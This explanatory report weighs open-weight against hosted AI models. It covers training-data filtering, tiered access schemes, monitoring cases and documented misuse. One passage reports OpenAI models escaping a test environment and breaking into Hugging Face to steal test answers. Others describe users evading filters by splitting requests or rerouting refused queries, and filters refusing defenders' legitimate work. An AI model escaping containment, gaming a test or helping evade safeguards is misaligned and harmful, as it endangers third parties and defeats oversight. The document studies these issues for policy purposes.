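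OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets. This seems to have achieved little, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might likewise gain little by training the model on the missing text. The result is consistent with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed almost everything their blocklist caught, because half of a large body of biology text can still teach a model a great deal. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare methods.

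### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

A filter works best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised, comes from a limited set of documents and is of little use to most people. Parts of biology come close to this. A model can help a student with genetics or a doctor with a diagnosis even if it has no information on how to make a virus more transmissible. Filtering mainly hinders scientists who work with dangerous pathogens for good reasons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a hosted model could let trusted users connect it to a separate database containing the missing knowledge. If an open-weight developer published the database too, it could not limit access to trusted users.

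Attacking software requires much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, because someone fixing a flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it. Bengio and colleagues note that coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work but also useful for attacks, so a developer that removed enough of it to stop attackers would lose much of what customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity as an open question about filtering.

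In OpenAI's worst-case test, extra cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. Refusals weren't a cause either, since even the unaltered model never refused these tasks. The model's main limitation was that it was poor at long, complicated work, which is what developers have been trying hardest to improve. About a year later, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself.

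Attackers can also give the model much of the information it needs, such as the code of the program they want to break into. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were good at using material they were given. Filtering might still remove collections of attack code from the training data and make a model somewhat less useful to criminals. None of these studies tried filtering for cybersecurity, so the case against it rests on how the skills overlap rather than on a failed experiment. Until an experiment shows that filtering works, a developer worried about its model's hacking ability has to control who can use the model, which it can do only while it keeps the weights private.

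## What do enforced access controls achieve, and what do they cost?

The operator of a hosted model can control its use in six ways, listed here roughly in the order a customer meets them. It can refuse to open an account, check the customer's identity, screen each request and response, monitor patterns across many of them, ban the account, and withdraw the model from everyone.

Monitoring matters because a request can look harmless when seen on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used the company's model Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these characters chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio had told users that everyone on the apps was human. Each conversation read like ordinary role play and did not reveal the fraud by itself.

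### Grok and the warning to users

An operator that hosts a model can apply these controls, but it may choose not to. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on the company's own computers and answers people on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit any picture posted there, and many users asked it to undress women and, in some cases, children.

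The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group checked a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children is based on only about a hundred pictures. The count doesn't show how many of the people pictured had consented, but even if only a small fraction of the images were made without consent, that would be a great deal of abuse.

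The first response was a warning from Musk on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools in public replies to paying subscribers, though non-subscribers could still use them in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

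For roughly two weeks, a hosted model had little more than a behavioural safeguard against this abuse, even though users were posting their requests in public, where X could read them. The later restrictions worked where X applied them. Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such images, but that the Grok chatbot still complied with 45 of 55 requests for sexualised pictures of the reporters.

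### Tiered access for security work

A filter that blocks attack code for everyone also obstructs the people who test the defences of hospitals and banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore adopted tiered access.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and later its successor, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access at first. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that the next expansion added roughly 150 more in 15 countries. Selection depended more on an organisation's size than on its need. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on a typical partner could affect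 more than 100 million people.

Other security professionals could apply to a separate scheme, which had only one level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
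| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations with testers whose core work is offensive | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, with filters loosened according to the tier. None permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Glasswing's members move to the top tier without a new review for current models.

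An individual must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house testers also need evidence of an established security programme, such as a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. They must confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Outside testing firms can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

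All of this means that an applicant has a reputation, and often a business, to lose, as the diamond dealers did. It doesn't prove what the applicant will do. Anthropic also limits how far access can spread. Approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission. If the firm's staff do the work, the client may see only finished results, not the model's raw output.

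OpenAI has taken a similar approach but opened it to more people from the start. In April it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme and gave users approved for the highest tier access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor. *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* now calls the scheme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. For individuals, the eligibility checks include identity and hardware security keys, small devices that a thief can't copy like a password. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

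In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for work that could be misused. A specialised model for drug discovery and similar research is available only to approved customers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from June.

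Someone must decide which questions belong in each tier. For this purpose, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 biology questions for *BioTIER* and sorted them into three sets. A model should refuse 249 of them to everyone except specially vetted biosecurity testers, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. It should answer another 149, such as those on general methods of virus engineering, only for verified researchers. It should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless or close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues hope that developers will adopt the same boundaries, because otherwise people can take refused questions to a less restrictive model.

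### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. The number of bans is weak evidence of how much harm they prevented, and the individual cases are more informative.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. It did not name the countries or institutions, and stressed that the people involved were working scientists and that it was not accusing them of intending harm.

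The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and governments. The ban achieved much less than the filter. The platform's operator was back within days, and later set up the service to send questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

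In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's better models confined this work to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. This is the best evidence in the disclosure that enforcement can reduce how much help a determined user gets, although Anthropic was assessing its own product.

The other three cases got past the filters. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes defeat the immune system would also help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on toxins largely without interruption, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.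 The company closed both researchers' accounts for using Claude from countries it does not serve, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would presumably have kept their account.

Monitoring can also catch misuse too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Filters blocked many of its requests but not all, partly because the group split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could run offline.

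Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse Anthropic described involved its most heavily protected models, Fable and Mythos. That is encouraging, but Mythos was closed to the general public and Fable came out only in June, near the end of the period.

### How people get round the controls

A ban works only if the account belongs to the person the operator wants to stop. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their activity appeared under the victim's name. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller whose single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Operators can limit the damage from stolen credentials by making them expire. A seven-day limit would have cut the criminals' use of the stolen key from about three weeks to one at most. Anthropic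 already requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting static or long-lived keys for that tier.

Stricter identity checks would not reveal what a person intends. The bird flu researcher had credible institutional backing and might well have passed an identity check if the institution had been in a permitted country. People may not even know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. The company still concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. Such programmes make sense for excluding anonymous strangers, but a government that wants a weapon can give its scientists genuine credentials.

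Developers can also use ordinary accounts to copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model to imitate them. This is common and legitimate when the owner agrees, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it covertly through thousands of false accounts. By its count, people linked to Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they moved to another. It attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi.

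Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with these companies. If the attributions are right, weak enforcement on hosted models has helped to build open-weight ones. Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its operator's filters, bans or identity checks. Anthropic also reports finding that a copied model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if few of the answers collected to train it concern those subjects.

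Enforcement sometimes made copying harder. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. It gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less protected. The safeguards therefore protected Fable's abilities, but Zhipu could still get similar ones from other models.

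### The Hugging Face investigation

Filters that block a larger share of dangerous requests also tend to block more legitimate ones. Marshall and colleagues cite a test of 32 language models that found a strong correlation between blocking toxic requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. A wrongful refusal may only irritate a student, but it can do more damage in an emergency.

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and spread through several internal networks over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own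 computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they could run themselves, and to test it before they needed it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026): "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." The company makes its money from open models, but its security team had tried hosted ones first. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that it made no sense to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway.

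On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the usual filters to measure what they could do. The models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and went to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had wrongly suspected either a hosted model that had been tricked or an unrestricted open-weight one. The controls that OpenAI applies to its customers did not restrain a model inside its own laboratory.

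OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic's Defense Access also covers the investigation of attacks, and the company says nobody needs special approval to review code or fix known flaws. These schemes would help a team that had already joined. A two-day wait is reasonable for a routine application but too long during a break-in, so defenders have to apply in advance, just as Hugging Face advises them to have their own model ready. Anthropic also warns that approved customers may still have permitted work blocked.

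*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by the privacy technology non-profit OpenMined, proposes instead that providers get technical proof of who is making a request and where the data came from. It argues that the hosted models were able to analyse the logs, and that the provider could have made a narrow exception if it had been able to verify both. OpenMined is promoting its own system, and an intruder who had already stolen a company's credentials might be able to present the same proof. But it identifies the right problem, because the provider could judge the request only by its text.

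The developers may not have been entirely free to loosen their filters. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made limits on cybersecurity capabilities a condition of releasing the models. It also reports that Nvidia responded to the refusals by forming an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards the move mostly as lobbying.

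### Privacy and exclusion

Monitoring requires the operator to keep what customers write. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its cybersecurity scheme, with exceptions for some organisations. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which describes an earlier version of the scheme, told API customers whose data Anthropic did not normally keep to set up a separate workspace where data would be retained. The company plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control, but that option is not yet generally available. A security team whose logs contain live passwords takes a risk by handing those logs to another company.

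Anthropic's biological cases illustrate how much an operator can learn about its users. One toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague, but Anthropic learned more from the conversations. The company argues that such knowledge could give governments early warning and, in extreme cases, lead to police action. It can see just as much when a customer is developing a medicine or defending a lawsuit. Customers also have to trust that the operator is running the service it advertises. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude, including requests that contained confidential company documents and working passwords.

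Verification also favours people backed by institutions. Independent researchers, however skilled, can get only Anthropic's lowest tier and need a paid plan. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These rules keep out shell companies that criminals have recently set up, but they also keep out honest new firms.

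Better documents won't help some applicants. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, said that Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These worries about misuse are sensible, but a hospital's security team may be unable to resolve them because it can't change the country it works in.

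*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for access tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. Anthropic's October rules partly address these questions by listing the evidence the company wants and allowing rejected applicants to reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still makes the decision and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

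Governments can also influence an operator's decisions about access. In June, a government order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all its customers, which showed foreign users that they could lose access overnight. RUSI, writing after the suspension, expects such episodes to push other countries towards open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

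## How much harm has been traced to openly available models?

The operator of a hosted model can describe what its banned customers were doing. Nobody can do that for a model on someone's own computer, so evidence about open-weight models has to come from police searches, criminals' conversations and malware analysis. A documented use is a case in which somebody did harm, or tried to, with a model's help. Much of what people cite as evidence of harm is instead a demonstrated capability, a test result that shows only what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it.

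### Child sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented harm from open models is the creation of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove such material, studied a dark-web forum whose users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law.

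It is rarely possible to tell from a picture which program made it, so the IWF learned about the tools from the forum's users, who discussed their methods. They favoured open image generators, above all Stable Diffusion. The IWF stressed that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. Some of the images showed real children, including past victims of abuse.

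The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These figures count only the videos its analysts found, so part of the rise may reflect changes in where they looked, but that could hardly explain a 260-fold increase.

Court cases provide firmer evidence about individual offenders. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic abuse images. Police learned of him because Instagram reported his account for sending some of the images to a boy. They might never have found him if he had kept the images on his laptop.

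Hosted models have caused this kind of harm too, as Grok did in the winter of 2025–26. X could restrict Grok within weeks, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that offenders already have.

### Fraud and cybercrime

Victims of fraud rarely learn which model the criminals used, or whether they used one. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Public accounts do not name the software used to make them.

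The best attempt to trace open models to criminal services is by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started with 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text. They checked settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic, and showed that 52 of the applications ran on open-weight models without working refusals. Of those 52, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code and 37 offered sexual role play.

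One role-play service had renamed its models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and the researchers identified the original models only by reading what its users wrote on Discord. Of the 52 applications, 25 used models whose licences forbade commercial use.

Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users taught newcomers to build their own instead of paying for criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. The search matched the names of known models, so it would have missed any seller who hid the model's name.

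The study measured what was available and did not count victims. Its broad categories also covered sexual role play between adults, which is often legal, and hacking tools, which professional testers also use. Its most popular "uncensored" model, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no refusals to remove because its developer had never trained it to refuse.

Investigators can sometimes identify the model from the malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a program that sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands it received to collect files from victims' computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's service, so in that case an operator could have refused the requests.

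A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock relied on a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that the attacker would run. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack. It therefore counts as a demonstrated capability, although early headlines treated it as a crime.

The most detailed accounts of AI-assisted cybercrime concern hosted models. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters who broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A suspected Russian espionage group had Claude rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

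Anthropic could reconstruct these operations because it had the attackers' conversations with its model. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own server, the victims would have lost the same data, but investigators might have learned only that somebody had broken in.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Because investigators see little of how criminals use open-weight models, governments have tested what the models can do. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. They published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

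One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earned credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

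The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one in the test, which had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had built in. The institutes also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they based their estimate of its overall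 cyber ability on the browser test alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the scores compare what the models can do, not how much help a criminal could get from them. Someone with an ordinary account would have run into filters on the American models but met little resistance from Kimi K3. For that person, the American models' lead was smaller than the difference in scores, and Kimi K3 may have been more useful.

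### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism (2026) tracks publicly known attacks and plots whose perpetrators used AI as what it calls an "operational assistant". The tracker covers terrorism, extremism and other mass violence. By July 2026 the organisation had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools, and linked them to more than 70 deaths.

Those totals do not separate open-weight models from hosted ones, so they can't show how much of the violence involved open models. A death linked to AI was also not necessarily caused by it. An attacker might have used a chatbot to learn how to build a bomb, or might have asked it something trivial the week before, so AI could have made a decisive difference in most of the attacks or in none. The 70 deaths are presumably everyone killed in attacks where AI played some part, and a few large attacks could account for most of them.

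The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a stricter rule, normally requiring that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. Its editors made an exception for a man who asked ChatGPT questions while preparing an explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. They judged ChatGPT's role secondary but included the case because it was one of the first prominent attacks of its kind. They knew about the questions because the police had released his logs.

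Other entries also involve ChatGPT and come from police or prosecutors. Israeli prosecutors accused a teenager in an indictment of consulting ChatGPT before an attempted attack on a police station in Tira in March 2025, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). In *Incident 1625* in the same database, French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosives while planning to attack the Louvre and members of the Jewish community in Paris. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious.

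*Tell me how to make a bomb*, by researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker probably includes some of the same plots, so adding the two totals would count those plots twice.

The fullest evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They said both main factions had used AI for weapons, tactics, security and post-mission reviews. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich found that the groups had "specialized units and internal training" for using AI, according to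 ADF Magazine.

Four of those six tools were hosted chatbots. Meta and DeepSeek also publish weights, but it is unclear from the names alone whether members used the companies' own services or someone else's copy of a model. The study relies entirely on what former fighters remembered and chose to tell an interviewer, but 27 people described similar practices, which makes their accounts hard to dismiss.

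Extremists may favour hosted models because these models are better and easier to use. Researchers who monitor extremist channels on Telegram told the German broadcaster DW that they had seen users sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. However, people who discuss their tools on Telegram are easier to observe than people who download a model and don't mention it.

Tests suggest that both open-weight and closed models could do more harm than they have. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, nine of the 27 models gave accurate and usable information about explosives or other weapons at least once. Only four of the 27 were closed, so at least five of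 the nine were open-weight. Anthropic found that open-weight models trailed its best models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, but were often still capable enough to cause concern.

Some specialists think the alarm is premature. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argue that many of the feared threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The cases so far fit that view fairly well. But a free model that answers every question is also cheap and easy to adapt, so terrorists' preference for such tools gives little reason to expect them to avoid it.

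### Biological weapons

No one is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with help from an AI model, open or hosted. The closest thing to documented misuse is five research projects that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, all of which came to light because Claude is a hosted model. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the work was legitimate, even with access to the conversations, because the research behind a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

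For open-weight models, the only evidence is of capability, from tests such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. These tests usually measure knowledge, and sceptics reply that making a weapon also takes practical skill that nobody can learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make a bomb. His case suggests that a determined amateur can get a long way from written instructions. But he managed without a language model, and his work was in chemistry rather than biology, so the case is better evidence against the sceptics' argument than for any particular estimate of what AI adds.

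The best hosted models may already help people with more resources do harm. In early 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so some have probably caught up with Opus 4.6 in general ability. They may still be weaker in biology, especially if their developers filtered the training data.

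In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Juelich, Stephen Casper and two other researchers. The paper examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

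Falsifiable predictions improve on the usual warnings because, after an attack, people can check whether the authors understood the danger. But predictions about how an attack would happen can mostly be tested only after one has happened. Until then, they can help developers and governments look for mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how likely an attack is and add nothing to the record of harm.

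### Marginal risk

How much of this harm should count against open models depends on what would have happened without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging open models by the risk they add, or marginal risk. OpenAI later applied this standard to gpt-oss.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then shows what risk open models add, judges how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

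When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because other tools already existed and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake intimate images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce. The finding about software flaws is now nearly three years old, and no open-weight model of that time could have completed the attack that Kimi K3 completed.

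Opponents of restriction argue that open models add little marginal risk. If a swindler can write the same email with a hosted model, or an attacker can find the same instructions through a search engine, then restricting open models, they say, burdens millions of legitimate users and prevents very little harm. The terrorism cases support this argument, since the identified attackers mostly used ChatGPT and did not need an open model.

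But Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found most of them too incomplete to show whether the marginal risk is high or low. This is a criticism of the evidence, though people sometimes quote it as a finding that the risk is low.

Open models may add little risk while the safeguards on hosted models are weak, and much more once those safeguards improve. A person who gets what they want from ChatGPT has no reason to download a model, but better filters on hosted models would give them a reason to. One platform in Anthropic's biological cases was already set up to send questions to more permissive models when Claude refused.

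### Harm that nobody observes

Supporters of restriction also reply that a small number of recorded cases proves little when nobody is monitoring how the models are used. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a surveillance tool, apparently linked to the Chinese state, that monitored Western social media for criticism of China. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page, the tool was believed to run on Meta's Llama. OpenAI discovered it, rather than Meta, because one of the tool's developers had used OpenAI's hosted model to debug the code.

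A made-up example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose operators notice one in five serious misuses of hosted models, while the police learn of one in 500 serious misuses of local copies of open models. Twenty recorded hosted cases would then represent 100 real ones, and a single recorded local case would represent 500. Open models would have been misused five times as often as hosted ones, but would account for only a twentieth as many recorded cases.

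Poor monitoring may hide some harm, which makes the short list of known cases less reassuring, but nobody knows the real detection rates, so this possibility does not establish that hidden harm exists. Some harms are also easier to miss than others. A fraud victim may never find out that AI was involved, and an abuse image may never leave its maker's computer. A mass killing cannot go unnoticed, and the police will search the killer's devices afterwards. The absence of a catastrophic attack traced to an open-weight model is therefore informative, because poor monitoring does not explain it.

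The absence of such attacks still provides little information, because capable open-weight models have existed for only a little over three years. If attacks happened at random, at an average of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would be e⁻³, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, we can therefore rule out only rates above about one a year. An average of one catastrophe every ten years would be dreadful, and there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. For most of this period, models were also much weaker than today's, so it is even less informative about the next three years.

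### Ten people among ten million

The severity of a harm matters as much as how many users intend it. The following example is purely illustrative.

An openly available model has ten million users, and one in a million intends harm. That makes ten people. If each of them commits a $1,000 fraud, the total loss is $10,000, which is trivial beside the value the other 9,999,990 users get from the model. Now suppose instead that each of the ten has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is

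10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000 deaths.

Users behave equally well in both cases. Their high average standard of behaviour is good enough in the fraud case but falls far short of what the killing case requires.

The example also shows why a clean record can mislead. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In that case nobody dies and the model looks safe, even though the expected toll before the attempts was 1,000 deaths.

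The answer depends on marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what people could already do with other tools. All 1,000 expected deaths are attributable to the model only if the ten people had no chance of success without it. If each already had a 0.9% chance using other tools, the model adds 0.1 percentage points, or 100 expected deaths. If each already had a 1% chance, it adds none. People who agree on every other number in the example can therefore disagree about whether to release the model because they assume different chances of success without it. Nobody has measured that chance for biological weapons.

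## What is the case against restricting open models?

Someone can accept that a few users of an open-weight model might do terrible harm and still oppose restricting it, because the restriction might fail or do more harm than it prevents. A government could bar developers from publishing weights, or companies from hosting or using weights that others have published. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

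The industry replied with Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, many of which sell chips, cloud services or open models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, so the two sides disagree less than their public quarrel suggests.

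### Displacement

Restricting open models may move risk instead of reducing it. Most countries cannot train a leading model themselves. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if these countries lose access to open models and get no supervised alternative, some people will use unapproved tools in secret, others will depend on foreign cloud companies, and others will turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how AI is used. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but expects this displacement to offset some of the gain.

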